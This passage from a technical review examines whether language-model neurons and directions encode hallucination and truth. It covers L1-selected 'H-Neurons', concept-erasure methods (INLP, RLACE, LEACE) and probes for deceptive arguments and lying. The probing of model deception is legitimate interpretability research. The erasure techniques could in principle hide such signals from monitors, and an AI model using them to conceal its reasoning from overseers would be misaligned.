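Gao and colleagues also argue that H-Neurons arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, rather than in the instruction tuning that later turns it into an assistant. They applied the classifiers trained on the assistant models, without changes, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers predicted wrong answers better than chance (AUROC above 0.5) for all six models on three datasets, and the AUROC was above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models.

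Their second piece of evidence is that instruction tuning changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. They ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1), so neurons picked at random would average 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small. For the Gemma and Llama models, they report only that the averages were above 0.58. The difference is statistically significant but can be small.

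The two tests show that a signal about wrong answers exists in base models and remains in the same neurons after tuning. They don't test whether those neurons also make a base model more compliant. That question is harder to pose because a base model continues text rather than following requests.

### Why an L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily between similar neurons

The L1 penalty is a good way to build a small detector and a poor way to list all the neurons that carry a signal. Suppose that neurons A and B are nearly duplicates, with B always responding exactly 1% more strongly than A, and that the best classifier needs a total score equal to twice A's response. The weights can produce that score in many ways:

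| Solution | Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 2.000 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Shared equally | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| All on B | 0 | 1.980 | 1.98 | 3.92 |

All three make identical predictions, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty. The L1 penalty is lowest when B has all the weight, so A isn't selected. If B responded 1% less strongly than A, A would be selected instead. A difference that small can easily come from the particular questions in the training set. The L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would keep both neurons in either case. Real neurons also have separate noise, so using both can improve the classifier's predictions somewhat. The problem is therefore worst when the neurons are highly correlated.

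Both the number and the identity of the selected neurons depend on the strength of the penalty. *Detection Is Not Enough*, a summary of the replication on Gemma 3 4B, reports that a penalty three times weaker raised the number of positive weights from 38 to 219 and the accuracy from 76.5% to 80.5%. The neuron with the largest weight in the original set had an AUROC of only 0.590 by itself, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron, and it was not selected under stronger penalties.

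The same λ also removes fewer neurons when there are more training examples, because the log-likelihood is summed over the examples and the penalty is not. This may partly explain why an L1 penalty kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons in a single layer when Vankadaru and colleagues used about 21,000 answers per model. These sets detected wrong answers about as well as 500 random neurons.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tried to make the selection more stable. They looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predict errors in each part of an invented reference, such as the title or author names. They added a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. For each part, between 30 and 224 of the 1.77 million neurons met this threshold with positive weights, and none met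 it when the labels were shuffled. The method removes neurons selected by chance, but it can also remove neurons that do carry the signal. For example, if two neurons are near-duplicates and each is selected in about half of the fits, neither reaches 60%. The L2 penalty reduces this risk by allowing both to be selected in the same fit, though it may not remove it.

### Five diagnostics

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) turned these concerns into a protocol and applied it to H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They first confirmed that detection works. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight gave 0.974 on BioASQ and four gave 0.628 on NQ-Open. In MedGemma, two to seven neurons gave AUROCs between 0.612 and 0.955. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they count a refusal as a wrong answer, which may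 make some wrong answers easier to detect.

The protocol then tests whether other neurons could replace the selected ones. For TriviaQA, Cavus and colleagues ran most of the diagnostics on a repeat of the experiment, which selected ten neurons instead of nine and brought the total across Gemma's three datasets to 22.

| Diagnostic | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a close correlate outside the set | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
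| Overlap between selections on resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons also ranked highest under an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The first diagnostic checks whether each selected neuron has a close correlate, defined as an unselected neuron whose correlation with it exceeds 0.7 in absolute value. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have one. In the second, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on five resampled versions of the training data and measured the overlap between each pair of selections as the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in either. For two sets of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six. The third diagnostic replaces the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and checks whether the same neurons rank highest. Very few do, as one would expect if each selected neuron represents a group of similar ones. This test is hard to pass because an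 L2 penalty spreads the weight so widely that the top ten of 348,160 neurons may be only slightly ahead of the next hundred.

The fourth diagnostic is an intervention with random neurons as a control. The fifth compares the neurons selected across datasets and models. Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ selections share four neurons, its TriviaQA and NQ-Open selections share one, and its BioASQ and NQ-Open selections share none. Random sets of these sizes would almost never share even one neuron. Three of Gemma's TriviaQA neurons also appear among MedGemma's BioASQ neurons. The L1 penalty thus seems to select from a limited pool of useful neurons, but which ones it selects depends on the data.

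Cavus and colleagues conclude that detection and localisation need separate evidence. Detection requires only a sufficient subset of neurons, which the H-Neurons study found. Localisation means that the model stores the signal in these neurons rather than others. Evidence for localisation should show at least that the selection is stable and that the excluded neurons are less informative than the selected ones.

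Vankadaru and colleagues found further evidence against localisation without relying on an L1 penalty. They ranked the neurons in a layer by their individual AUROC, once using CETT as the measure of activity and once using only the first factor of the activation, f(gᵢ·h). Probes on the two measures performed almost equally well, but the two lists of the 50 best neurons shared only one to four neurons. The lists also changed almost completely between the last token of the prompt and the first token of the answer.

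### Does switching the neurons off make answers more accurate?

If H-Neurons produced hallucinations, switching them off should make a model's answers more accurate. Cavus and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested this against random neurons, with these results in percent:

| Study and model | Accuracy on | Unchanged model | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
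| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Titles of references | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Authors of references | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Venues of references | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |

On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472. Cavus and colleagues take this statistically significant fall as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. But their test compares the altered model with the unaltered one, and altering random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 0.482. That is more than half of the fall, and it leaves a difference of one percentage point between the selected and random neurons. On BioASQ, altering the random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as altering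 the selected ones, and in the opposite direction. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like mild damage than control over hallucination.

The fall in accuracy doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, though. On their account, switching off H-Neurons makes a model less likely to attempt an answer. It might then say "I don't know" more often, and Cavus and colleagues' scoring would count those responses as errors even if the model made up fewer answers. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately would show whether this happened.

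Other attempts to change factual accuracy had almost no detectable effect. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) switched off H-Neurons in three models in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, and the rate of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But most of their tasks require the model to pick one of a few labels, so they were unlikely to reveal a weaker tendency to answer. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant difference between targeted steering and controls in any of 16 comparisons, although some comparisons had too few wrong answers to detect a modest effect.

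The references in Chen and colleagues' study are the exception. With the selected neurons off, Qwen got more titles and authors right, though not more years or venues. But each condition involved only about 100 references, so the gain on titles was only six or seven references. Switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large loss for so few neurons, which makes the selected ones look better by comparison. Quadrupling the activations of the title neurons cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but accuracy on every other part of the references also fell sharply, which suggests a general breakdown rather than a specific effect on titles.

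The intervention evidence for H-Neurons is therefore better for compliance than for hallucination, even though hallucination is what the neurons were selected to predict.

### Transfer between kinds of question

A shared hallucination signal should let a detector trained on one subject work on another. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using six datasets that covered general knowledge, law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and code vulnerabilities. They trained an L1 classifier on each dataset and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the dataset used for training and 0.563 on the others. The table gives averages over the five models.

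| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
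| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature and that different domains involve different neurons. In some models, a classifier trained on one domain tended to make reversed predictions on another. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, although that test had only 66 examples.

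These errors are probably not all hallucinations. A model hallucinates when it presents something invented as fact. When it labels a sentence about a company's profits "neutral" and the annotators chose "positive", it has misread the sentence it was given or judged it differently. In the moral dataset, a wrong answer is a disagreement with human judgements. In the code dataset, the model has to say whether a function contains a vulnerability, and if it can't tell, its errors are close to random and no internal signal could predict them. This may be why even the classifiers trained on code reached only 0.585 there. The study measures the correctness of answers in general, and there was little reason to expect a single signal to cover all of these cases.

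The choice of labels doesn't fully explain the weak transfer between domains. Leaving out code raised the cross-domain average only from 0.563 to 0.590. General knowledge and school science both test facts, but transfer between them was still weak, at 0.604 in one direction and 0.559 in the other.

Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer in Gemma 3 4B. All six transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open were above chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The classifier trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected on the two datasets don't overlap. This again suggests that the signal extends beyond any one selection. The decision thresholds transferred less well. The BioASQ classifier ranked NQ-Open answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.646, but its balanced accuracy at its original threshold was exactly 50%.

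The two studies' results most likely differ because of the form of the questions. Cavus and colleagues' three datasets all ask for a short factual answer in the model's own words. Among Vaddi and Vaddi's six, only the general-knowledge questions do. The legal and science datasets are the only two with lettered multiple-choice options, and classifiers transfer best between them (0.698 and 0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to the structured reasoning that law and science share, but the shared format is a simpler explanation. Format could also explain the backwards results. If a model says "yes" too often on one dataset and "no" too often on another, a classifier that learned from the first to associate "yes" with errors will rank the second dataset's answers the wrong way round.

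Vankadaru and colleagues' results, from datasets that cover a single subject in different formats, suggest the same conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, detectors transferred well between two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with AUROCs of 0.762 and 0.821. Between those exams and expert-labelled yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, AUROCs were only 0.543 to 0.630. Transfer from the exams to a second, automatically generated set of abstract questions was better, at 0.695 and 0.856, but that set contained just 89 wrong answers.

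The studies also differ in other ways that could affect transfer. Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which gives a cleaner contrast than the single answers Vaddi and Vaddi used. Vaddi and Vaddi also left out CETT's division by the layer's output, so their classifiers may be more sensitive to overall differences in activity between datasets. Some of their test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

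Format is probably not the only thing that limits transfer, since Chen and colleagues also found poor transfer between parts of a single reference. Probes trained on the residual stream detected errors in each part with an AUROC of 0.812 to 0.922, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 when applied to a different part. The subject and overall format were the same, but the probes read very different tokens, such as the digits of a year and a list of names.

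## How many directions must be removed to erase the signal

In the hypothetical layer of 4,096 neurons, truth shifted every neuron slightly, but the whole shift lay along one direction, so testing neurons doesn't show how many dimensions an honesty-related signal occupies. Researchers try to count the dimensions by erasing the signal. They find a direction that reveals the label, remove it from the activations and train a new probe on what remains. If truth lies along one direction, the new probe should do no better than guessing.

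Removing a direction w from an activation vector x means subtracting the part of x that points along w:

x′ = x − ((w·x)/(w·w)) w

After this edit, w·x′ is zero for every input, so the old probe gives every input the same score. Finding out whether a probe with different weights would still work requires training a new one.

### INLP, RLACE and LEACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal:

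1. Train a linear probe to predict the label, and call its weights w₁.
2. Remove w₁ from every activation vector, using the formula above.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, remove its direction w₂, and continue until a new probe can only guess.

If uᵢ is wᵢ divided by its length, the complete edit after n rounds multiplies each activation vector by

P = (I − uₙuₙᵀ) ⋯ (I − u₂u₂ᵀ)(I − u₁u₁ᵀ)

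Each probe's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions. Researchers often treat n as the number of directions that encode the label. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupied "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". A small neural network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP blocks only linear probes.

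Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) fixes the number of directions in advance, then chooses the ones whose removal makes a linear probe's error as large as possible, while the probe is trained to minimise that error. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, from which a linear probe could predict the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one RLACE direction cut accuracy to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. One round of INLP cut it only to 99.0%, and INLP needed about 100 rounds to match RLACE.

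Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) replaces the search with a formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear probes do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. With two classes there is only one difference between averages to remove, δ = μ_true − μ_false. One direction is therefore always enough. LEACE removes it with the smallest possible change to the activations, which for two classes is

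x′ = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the overall average and the covariance matrix Σ describes how the coordinates vary together. A simpler method, mean projection, just removes δ with the ordinary projection formula. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection protected gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

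The guarantee concerns a probe's average loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to AUROC. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 for false statements, while for true ones it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but ranking statements by the negative of this coordinate puts a true one above a false one 75% of the time, an AUROC of 0.75. An AUROC somewhat above 0.5 after erasure can therefore come from a difference in the shape of the two distributions.

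### Up to a hundred directions for deceptive arguments

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied INLP to a label close to lying. They took questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, reduced each to two options, and had a model write a short persuasive argument for one of them. Arguments for the wrong option counted as deceptive. The six models were four sizes of Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and two DeepSeek reasoning models from the same family (1.5 and 7 billion). Linear probes read the residual stream at the final token.

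Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. Even at the best layer, accuracy was below 70% in the models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, compared with about 80% in the 7B and 14B Qwen models and over 90% in DeepSeek 7B.

It took about 20 rounds of INLP to reduce the probes to chance accuracy in Qwen 3B, and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. Boxo and colleagues conclude that many directions encode deception, and suspect that more capable models have more of them.

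Other explanations fit the same trend. A probe that starts at 80% or 90% has further to fall than one that starts below 70%. The larger models also have wider residual streams (5,120 dimensions in Qwen 14B versus 2,048 in Qwen 3B), so INLP has more dimensions in which to find remaining signal. The deception label is also debatable, because the prompt told the model which option to defend and allowed it to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments may not capture true deception.

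### One direction or more than 32

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied two erasure methods to the same models and got results that seem to contradict each other. The label was whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question was correct. Both the right and the wrong answers came from the dataset and were not generated by the models. Linear probes on the residual stream reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5-14B. The erasure tests covered five of these models, and the table gives the AUROC before and after each method.

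| Model | Before erasure | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |

RLACE removed a single direction here, which suggests that the signal is one-dimensional, while INLP's results suggest that more than 32 dimensions carry it. Cho and colleagues favour a low-dimensional account, but they don't conclude from the RLACE result that the signal is one-dimensional. They point out that removing one direction is enough in theory for any two-class label, so RLACE would succeed whether the underlying mechanism had one dimension or eight.

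### Why INLP can remove the wrong direction

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that INLP's count depends on the coordinate system, even when changing coordinates loses no information.

Their example has two dimensions. Let S and N be independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of S, and N is noise. The activations are (S + aN, N), where a sets how much noise gets into the first coordinate. Subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first gives S, so the best linear probe has weights (1, −a).

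With a = 0, the activations are (S, N) and the probe's direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, N), which contains nothing about S, so INLP stops after one round.

With a = 1, the activations are (S + N, N) and the probe's direction is (1, −1). The probe's score is S, and the squared length of its direction is 2, so INLP subtracts S/2 times (1, −1):

(S + N, N) − (S/2)(1, −1) = (N + S/2, N + S/2)

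The edit mixes S into the second coordinate, which did not contain it before. Only the component along (1, 1) remains, and it equals (S + 2N)/√2. Its correlation with S is 1/√5. When two normal variables have correlation ρ, their signs agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so a new probe can still predict the label with about 65% accuracy. INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only dimension left.

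The removal goes wrong because the probe reads the second coordinate only to cancel the noise in the first. The averages of the two classes differ along (1, 0), and a single edit that targets this difference works perfectly:

| Edit to (S + N, N) | Result | Best linear guess at the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | (S + N, N) | always right |
| Remove the probe's direction (INLP, first round) | (N + S/2, N + S/2) | right 65% of the time |
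| Set the first coordinate to zero (mean projection) | (0, N) | right 50% of the time |
| LEACE | (N, N) | right 50% of the time |

LEACE uses the same score as the probe but subtracts it along the difference between the averages. In this example, it removes S and leaves all the noise.

The choice of coordinates could be arbitrary in a real network too. If a layer held (S + N, N) instead of (S, N), the weights that read it could undo the mixing, and the network would compute the same thing. This applies best to the residual stream because, as Gurnee and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't depend on its axes the way MLP neurons do.

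The count can also be wrong by much more than one. In an eight-dimensional version with two relevant dimensions, Jin and colleagues got a count of two when they only rotated the coordinates, but when they stretched the coordinates unevenly, they got eight, the maximum, in all 200 cases. The effect also appeared in features from a video model, V-JEPA2, labeled by whether a hand was touching an object. Before erasure, probes scored 0.822 in the original coordinates and in five mixed versions. After ten removals, new probes scored 0.665 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 in the mixed versions.

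The coordinates of a language model's activations are also correlated, so probes trained on them use some coordinates to cancel noise in others. This could explain why 32 rounds of INLP left a signal that one RLACE edit removed. Both results are therefore compatible with the signal being one-dimensional, though this doesn't show that it is.

### How sample size affects both methods

INLP can also leave signal behind when training data is scarce. Cho and colleagues trained their probes on 640 to 1,280 answers per dataset, while the residual stream of Qwen2-7B has 3,584 dimensions, enough for a probe to fit noise. In GPT-2, the first INLP probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data, but probes on this model reached only about 0.80 on new questions. The direction that INLP removed must therefore have been partly noise, so removing it would have taken out only part of the real signal.

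Jin and colleagues measured this effect on artificial data with 1,024 dimensions, where the label depended on only one coordinate. They estimated the difference between the class averages, removed that direction from the data, and trained a new probe on fresh examples. The new probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 when the estimate came from 100 examples, and 0.572 when it came from 8,000. Neither figure is evidence of a second signal dimension, because the data had only one.

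Reusing data can make an eraser look more effective than it is. If an edit equalises the class averages in a training set, a new linear probe trained on that set can't learn to separate the classes, so it will perform at chance on the test set even if the signal is still there. Jin and colleagues therefore used separate examples to estimate the edit, train the new probe and test it. If the TruthfulQA comparison used the same answers to find the RLACE direction and train the new probe, part of the fall to 0.5 was due to this reuse.

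### Estimating the dimensions without erasure

Cho and colleagues support their low-dimensional account with two other methods. The first, partial least squares (PLS), ranks directions by how strongly they vary with the label. They trained probes on the first k of these and found that AUROC peaked with two to eight dimensions in all 11 models. For Mistral-7B, it was 0.860 with one dimension, 0.902 with five and 0.849 with 32. They argue that if many directions carried the signal, adding more wouldn't lower AUROC.

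That argument is weak, because extra dimensions also give the probe more noise to fit. With about a thousand labels, performance could decline even if each added direction carried a little signal. A peak at two or more dimensions also does not rule out a one-dimensional signal. In the example with activations (S + N, N), the first PLS direction is (1, 0). It gives S + N, whose sign matches the label 75% of the time. Adding the second dimension raises accuracy to 100%, but only because the probe can then subtract the noise.

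The second method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a k-dimensional subspace in which swapping the activations of a right and a wrong answer flips how a classifier labels them. In five models, the best k was between one and five. Cho and colleagues regard this as their only real limit on the number of causal dimensions. But one dimension came within about 0.01 of the best AUROC in every model, so the test can hardly distinguish one dimension from five. The test also measures changes in the output of a classifier that reads stored activations, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the language model uses when it answers.

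Steering did change what the models wrote. Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA was 61% when Cho and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction and 52% when they added it. A random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The model's answers therefore respond to the probe's direction, though other directions might also affect them.

The same study also gives an example of a signal that is low-dimensional but spread over many SAE features. Cho and colleagues tested an SAE with 24,576 features on GPT-2. No single feature explained more than 6% of the variance in correctness, while a linear probe explained over 35%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the SAE came from layer 6 and probes worked best at the last layer. But we would expect such a gap if the truth direction combines many of the features that the SAE learned.

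### Refitting the probe after an ablation

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that researchers need to check that ablating a probe's direction has removed the information before concluding from the model's unchanged behaviour that it doesn't need that information.

Removing one probe's direction doesn't show whether the model needs the information, because the layer may store it elsewhere too. Suppose a layer stores a binary quantity y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the model also reads the first copy, its performance collapses, even though y is still available. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it depends on y. Training a new probe on the edited activations reveals the problem, because the new probe can read y from the second copy.

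Jiang ran this check on small sequence models trained on formal tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, composing permutations of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang tested 15 combinations of task and architecture, with four training runs of each. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs.

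Removing more directions changed the conclusion by showing that the models did rely on the probed information, which the first test had failed to remove. On the first two tasks, deleting one probe direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the directions that INLP found removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 4%.

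Many of these runs reached INLP's limit of 100 directions in layers with only 128 dimensions. For the reasons Jin and colleagues give, that doesn't mean the quantities occupied 100 dimensions. But a large subspace is still useful for removing a quantity, as long as removing a random one of the same size does little damage. On the bracket task, removing random subspaces of 100 dimensions reduced the models' accuracy by 31% to 64%, so Jiang compared subspaces of 32 dimensions instead.

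Successfully erasing a signal may not stop a model from using it. In one run, INLP removed 23 directions and left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, close to chance, yet the model still solved the task. It may have used the information in a form that linear probes can't detect.

These results support refitting as a check on ablation experiments, but none of the tasks involves truth or lying, so the results aren't evidence about how language models store honesty-related signals. If removing a truth direction doesn't change a model's answers, the experiment would need to pass the same check before researchers could conclude that the model doesn't use the signal.

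### What a count says about a distributed signal

Neither kind of erasure result can settle whether an honesty-related signal is distributed. With two classes, one well-chosen removal always defeats linear probes, given enough data to find it. A high INLP count may only reflect correlated noise or a small sample, which is also a reason for caution about the INLP results of Moustafa and colleagues. And neither number shows how many neurons are involved:

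| Activations | Coordinates that reveal the label by themselves | INLP rounds | Fewest directions that erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (S, N) | one of two | 1 | 1 |
| (S + N, N) | one of two | 2 | 1 |
| (y, y) | both | 1 or 2, depending on the probe's weights | 1 |
| 4,096 neurons with equal shifts and independent noise | all, each very weakly | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the label is redundant, but removing the direction (1, 1) erases both copies. So a signal can be redundant across components even if removing one direction erases it.

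Jin and colleagues show that the number of directions INLP must remove no longer depends on the coordinate system if INLP measures angles using the covariance of the activations. But a least-squares probe then points along the difference between the class averages, so with two classes and unlimited data, INLP always needs to remove just one direction. In that case, the count can't show whether the signal is sparse or distributed.

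Counting directions across several kinds of truth would be more informative. Suppose the activations for true statements average (1, 0) in one dataset and (0, 1) in another, and those for false statements average the negatives of these. In the combined data, the true and false averages differ along (1, 1), so removing that direction satisfies LEACE's condition. But true statements in the first dataset now average (1/2, −1/2) and false ones (−1/2, 1/2), so a probe trained on that dataset alone still works there, though it gets the labels backwards on the second dataset.

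Ravfogel and colleagues gave a similar warning about gender, which may be unreadable across a whole dataset of biographies but readable within the nurses' biographies. In practice, truth directions can differ greatly between datasets. Cho and colleagues found that the directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Ying and colleagues' truth probes failed on two kinds of lying, which also suggests that there is more than one truth direction.

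Erasing truth from both hypothetical datasets separately takes two directions. This count doesn't depend on the coordinate system, because an invertible change of coordinates can't turn two independent directions into one.

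## Whether one direction serves every kind of truth and lie

The number of truth directions in a model depends on how closely the directions for different kinds of statement align. If two datasets have perpendicular truth directions, removing the truth information from both means erasing two directions. The first studies suggested that one direction served many kinds of factual statement. Researchers then needed a second direction to account for negation, and some kinds of lying seem to require others.

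### From one direction to two

Marks and Tegmark first argued for a single direction, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements, labeled true or false, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

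Such a probe might only detect whether text is probable. Probes trained to detect that, on nonfactual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely token, did worse than chance on some datasets where false statements are more probable than true ones. Negated statements are one example, because a model predicts that "The city of Paris is not in" will continue with "France".

They also shifted the activations while the model judged statements about Spanish words to be TRUE or FALSE. Shifting them along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, moved Llama-2-13B 85% of the way from its usual verdict on false statements to its usual verdict on true ones, and 97% of the way in reverse. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data classified statements about as accurately, but its direction moved the verdict only 33%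 and 52% of the way. The direction from nonfactual text moved it 70% and 54%, so some of the effect may come from making a statement seem likely.

Negation was the main exception to the single direction. In a middle layer of Llama-2-13B, plain statements about cities and their negations separated along nearly perpendicular axes. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. One responds to truth whatever the wording, and the other reverses when the statement contains "not". Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Then the activations are roughly

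x = c + t·g + t·p·q

where c is a constant, g is the general direction and q the polarity-sensitive one. True and false statements differ along g + q when they are plain and along g − q when they are negated. If g and q are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these two differences is

(|g|² − |q|²) / (|g|² + |q|²)

A probe trained on plain statements therefore works on negated ones when g is longer than q, fails when they are equally long, and gives reversed answers when q is longer. Vicidomini found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the cosine was −0.415. A direction fitted to plain statements scored an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954.

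Bürger and colleagues studied only one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction became the stronger of the two, and probes trained on plain statements worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing. For this shift in balance, the formula gives the same sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of Llama-2-13B, where the axes for plain and negated statements were first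 opposite, then perpendicular and finally aligned.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports three perpendicular directions in Llama-2. Only two carry information about truth, the same number that Bürger and colleagues found. The first separates true statements from false ones. The second, like q, separates statements by whether they would be true without the "not". The third separates them only by whether they contain a "not".

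*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another second dimension. Averaged over 16 models, the direction that identifies true statements was not the opposite of the one that identifies false statements, and together they spanned almost two dimensions. But the probes were multiclass, so each direction had to separate its class from everything else. This could keep the two directions from being opposites even if truth and falsehood lay on one axis.

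The general direction is also clearer in some models than in others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found consistent truth directions mainly in more capable models, particularly when statements were negated.

### Why a model would learn a linear code for truth

Training a model to predict text doesn't directly reward it for separating true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to separate them anyway because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognises one false statement can then expect another and predict the following words better.

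Their evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, and an article can report many such events without making a false claim.

Their main evidence is a toy model. Each training sequence has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects (such as "the capital of France") and y and y′ are attributes (such as "Paris"). With probability ρ both attributes are right, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading saves the model an average of

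−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits in predicting y′. That is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The simplest version has a single attention layer that averages over the tokens so far. Training teaches it to add the attribute g(x) that it expects for subject x and to subtract x itself. For the attribute y, it adds the subject to which y belongs, g⁻¹(y), and subtracts y. Together the two tokens contribute

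−α₁x + β₁g(x) + α₂g⁻¹(y) − β₂y

with positive coefficients. If y is the right attribute, then g(x) = y and g⁻¹(y) = x, so the terms cancel in pairs. With all four coefficients equal to 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for a right attribute and 4 for a wrong one.

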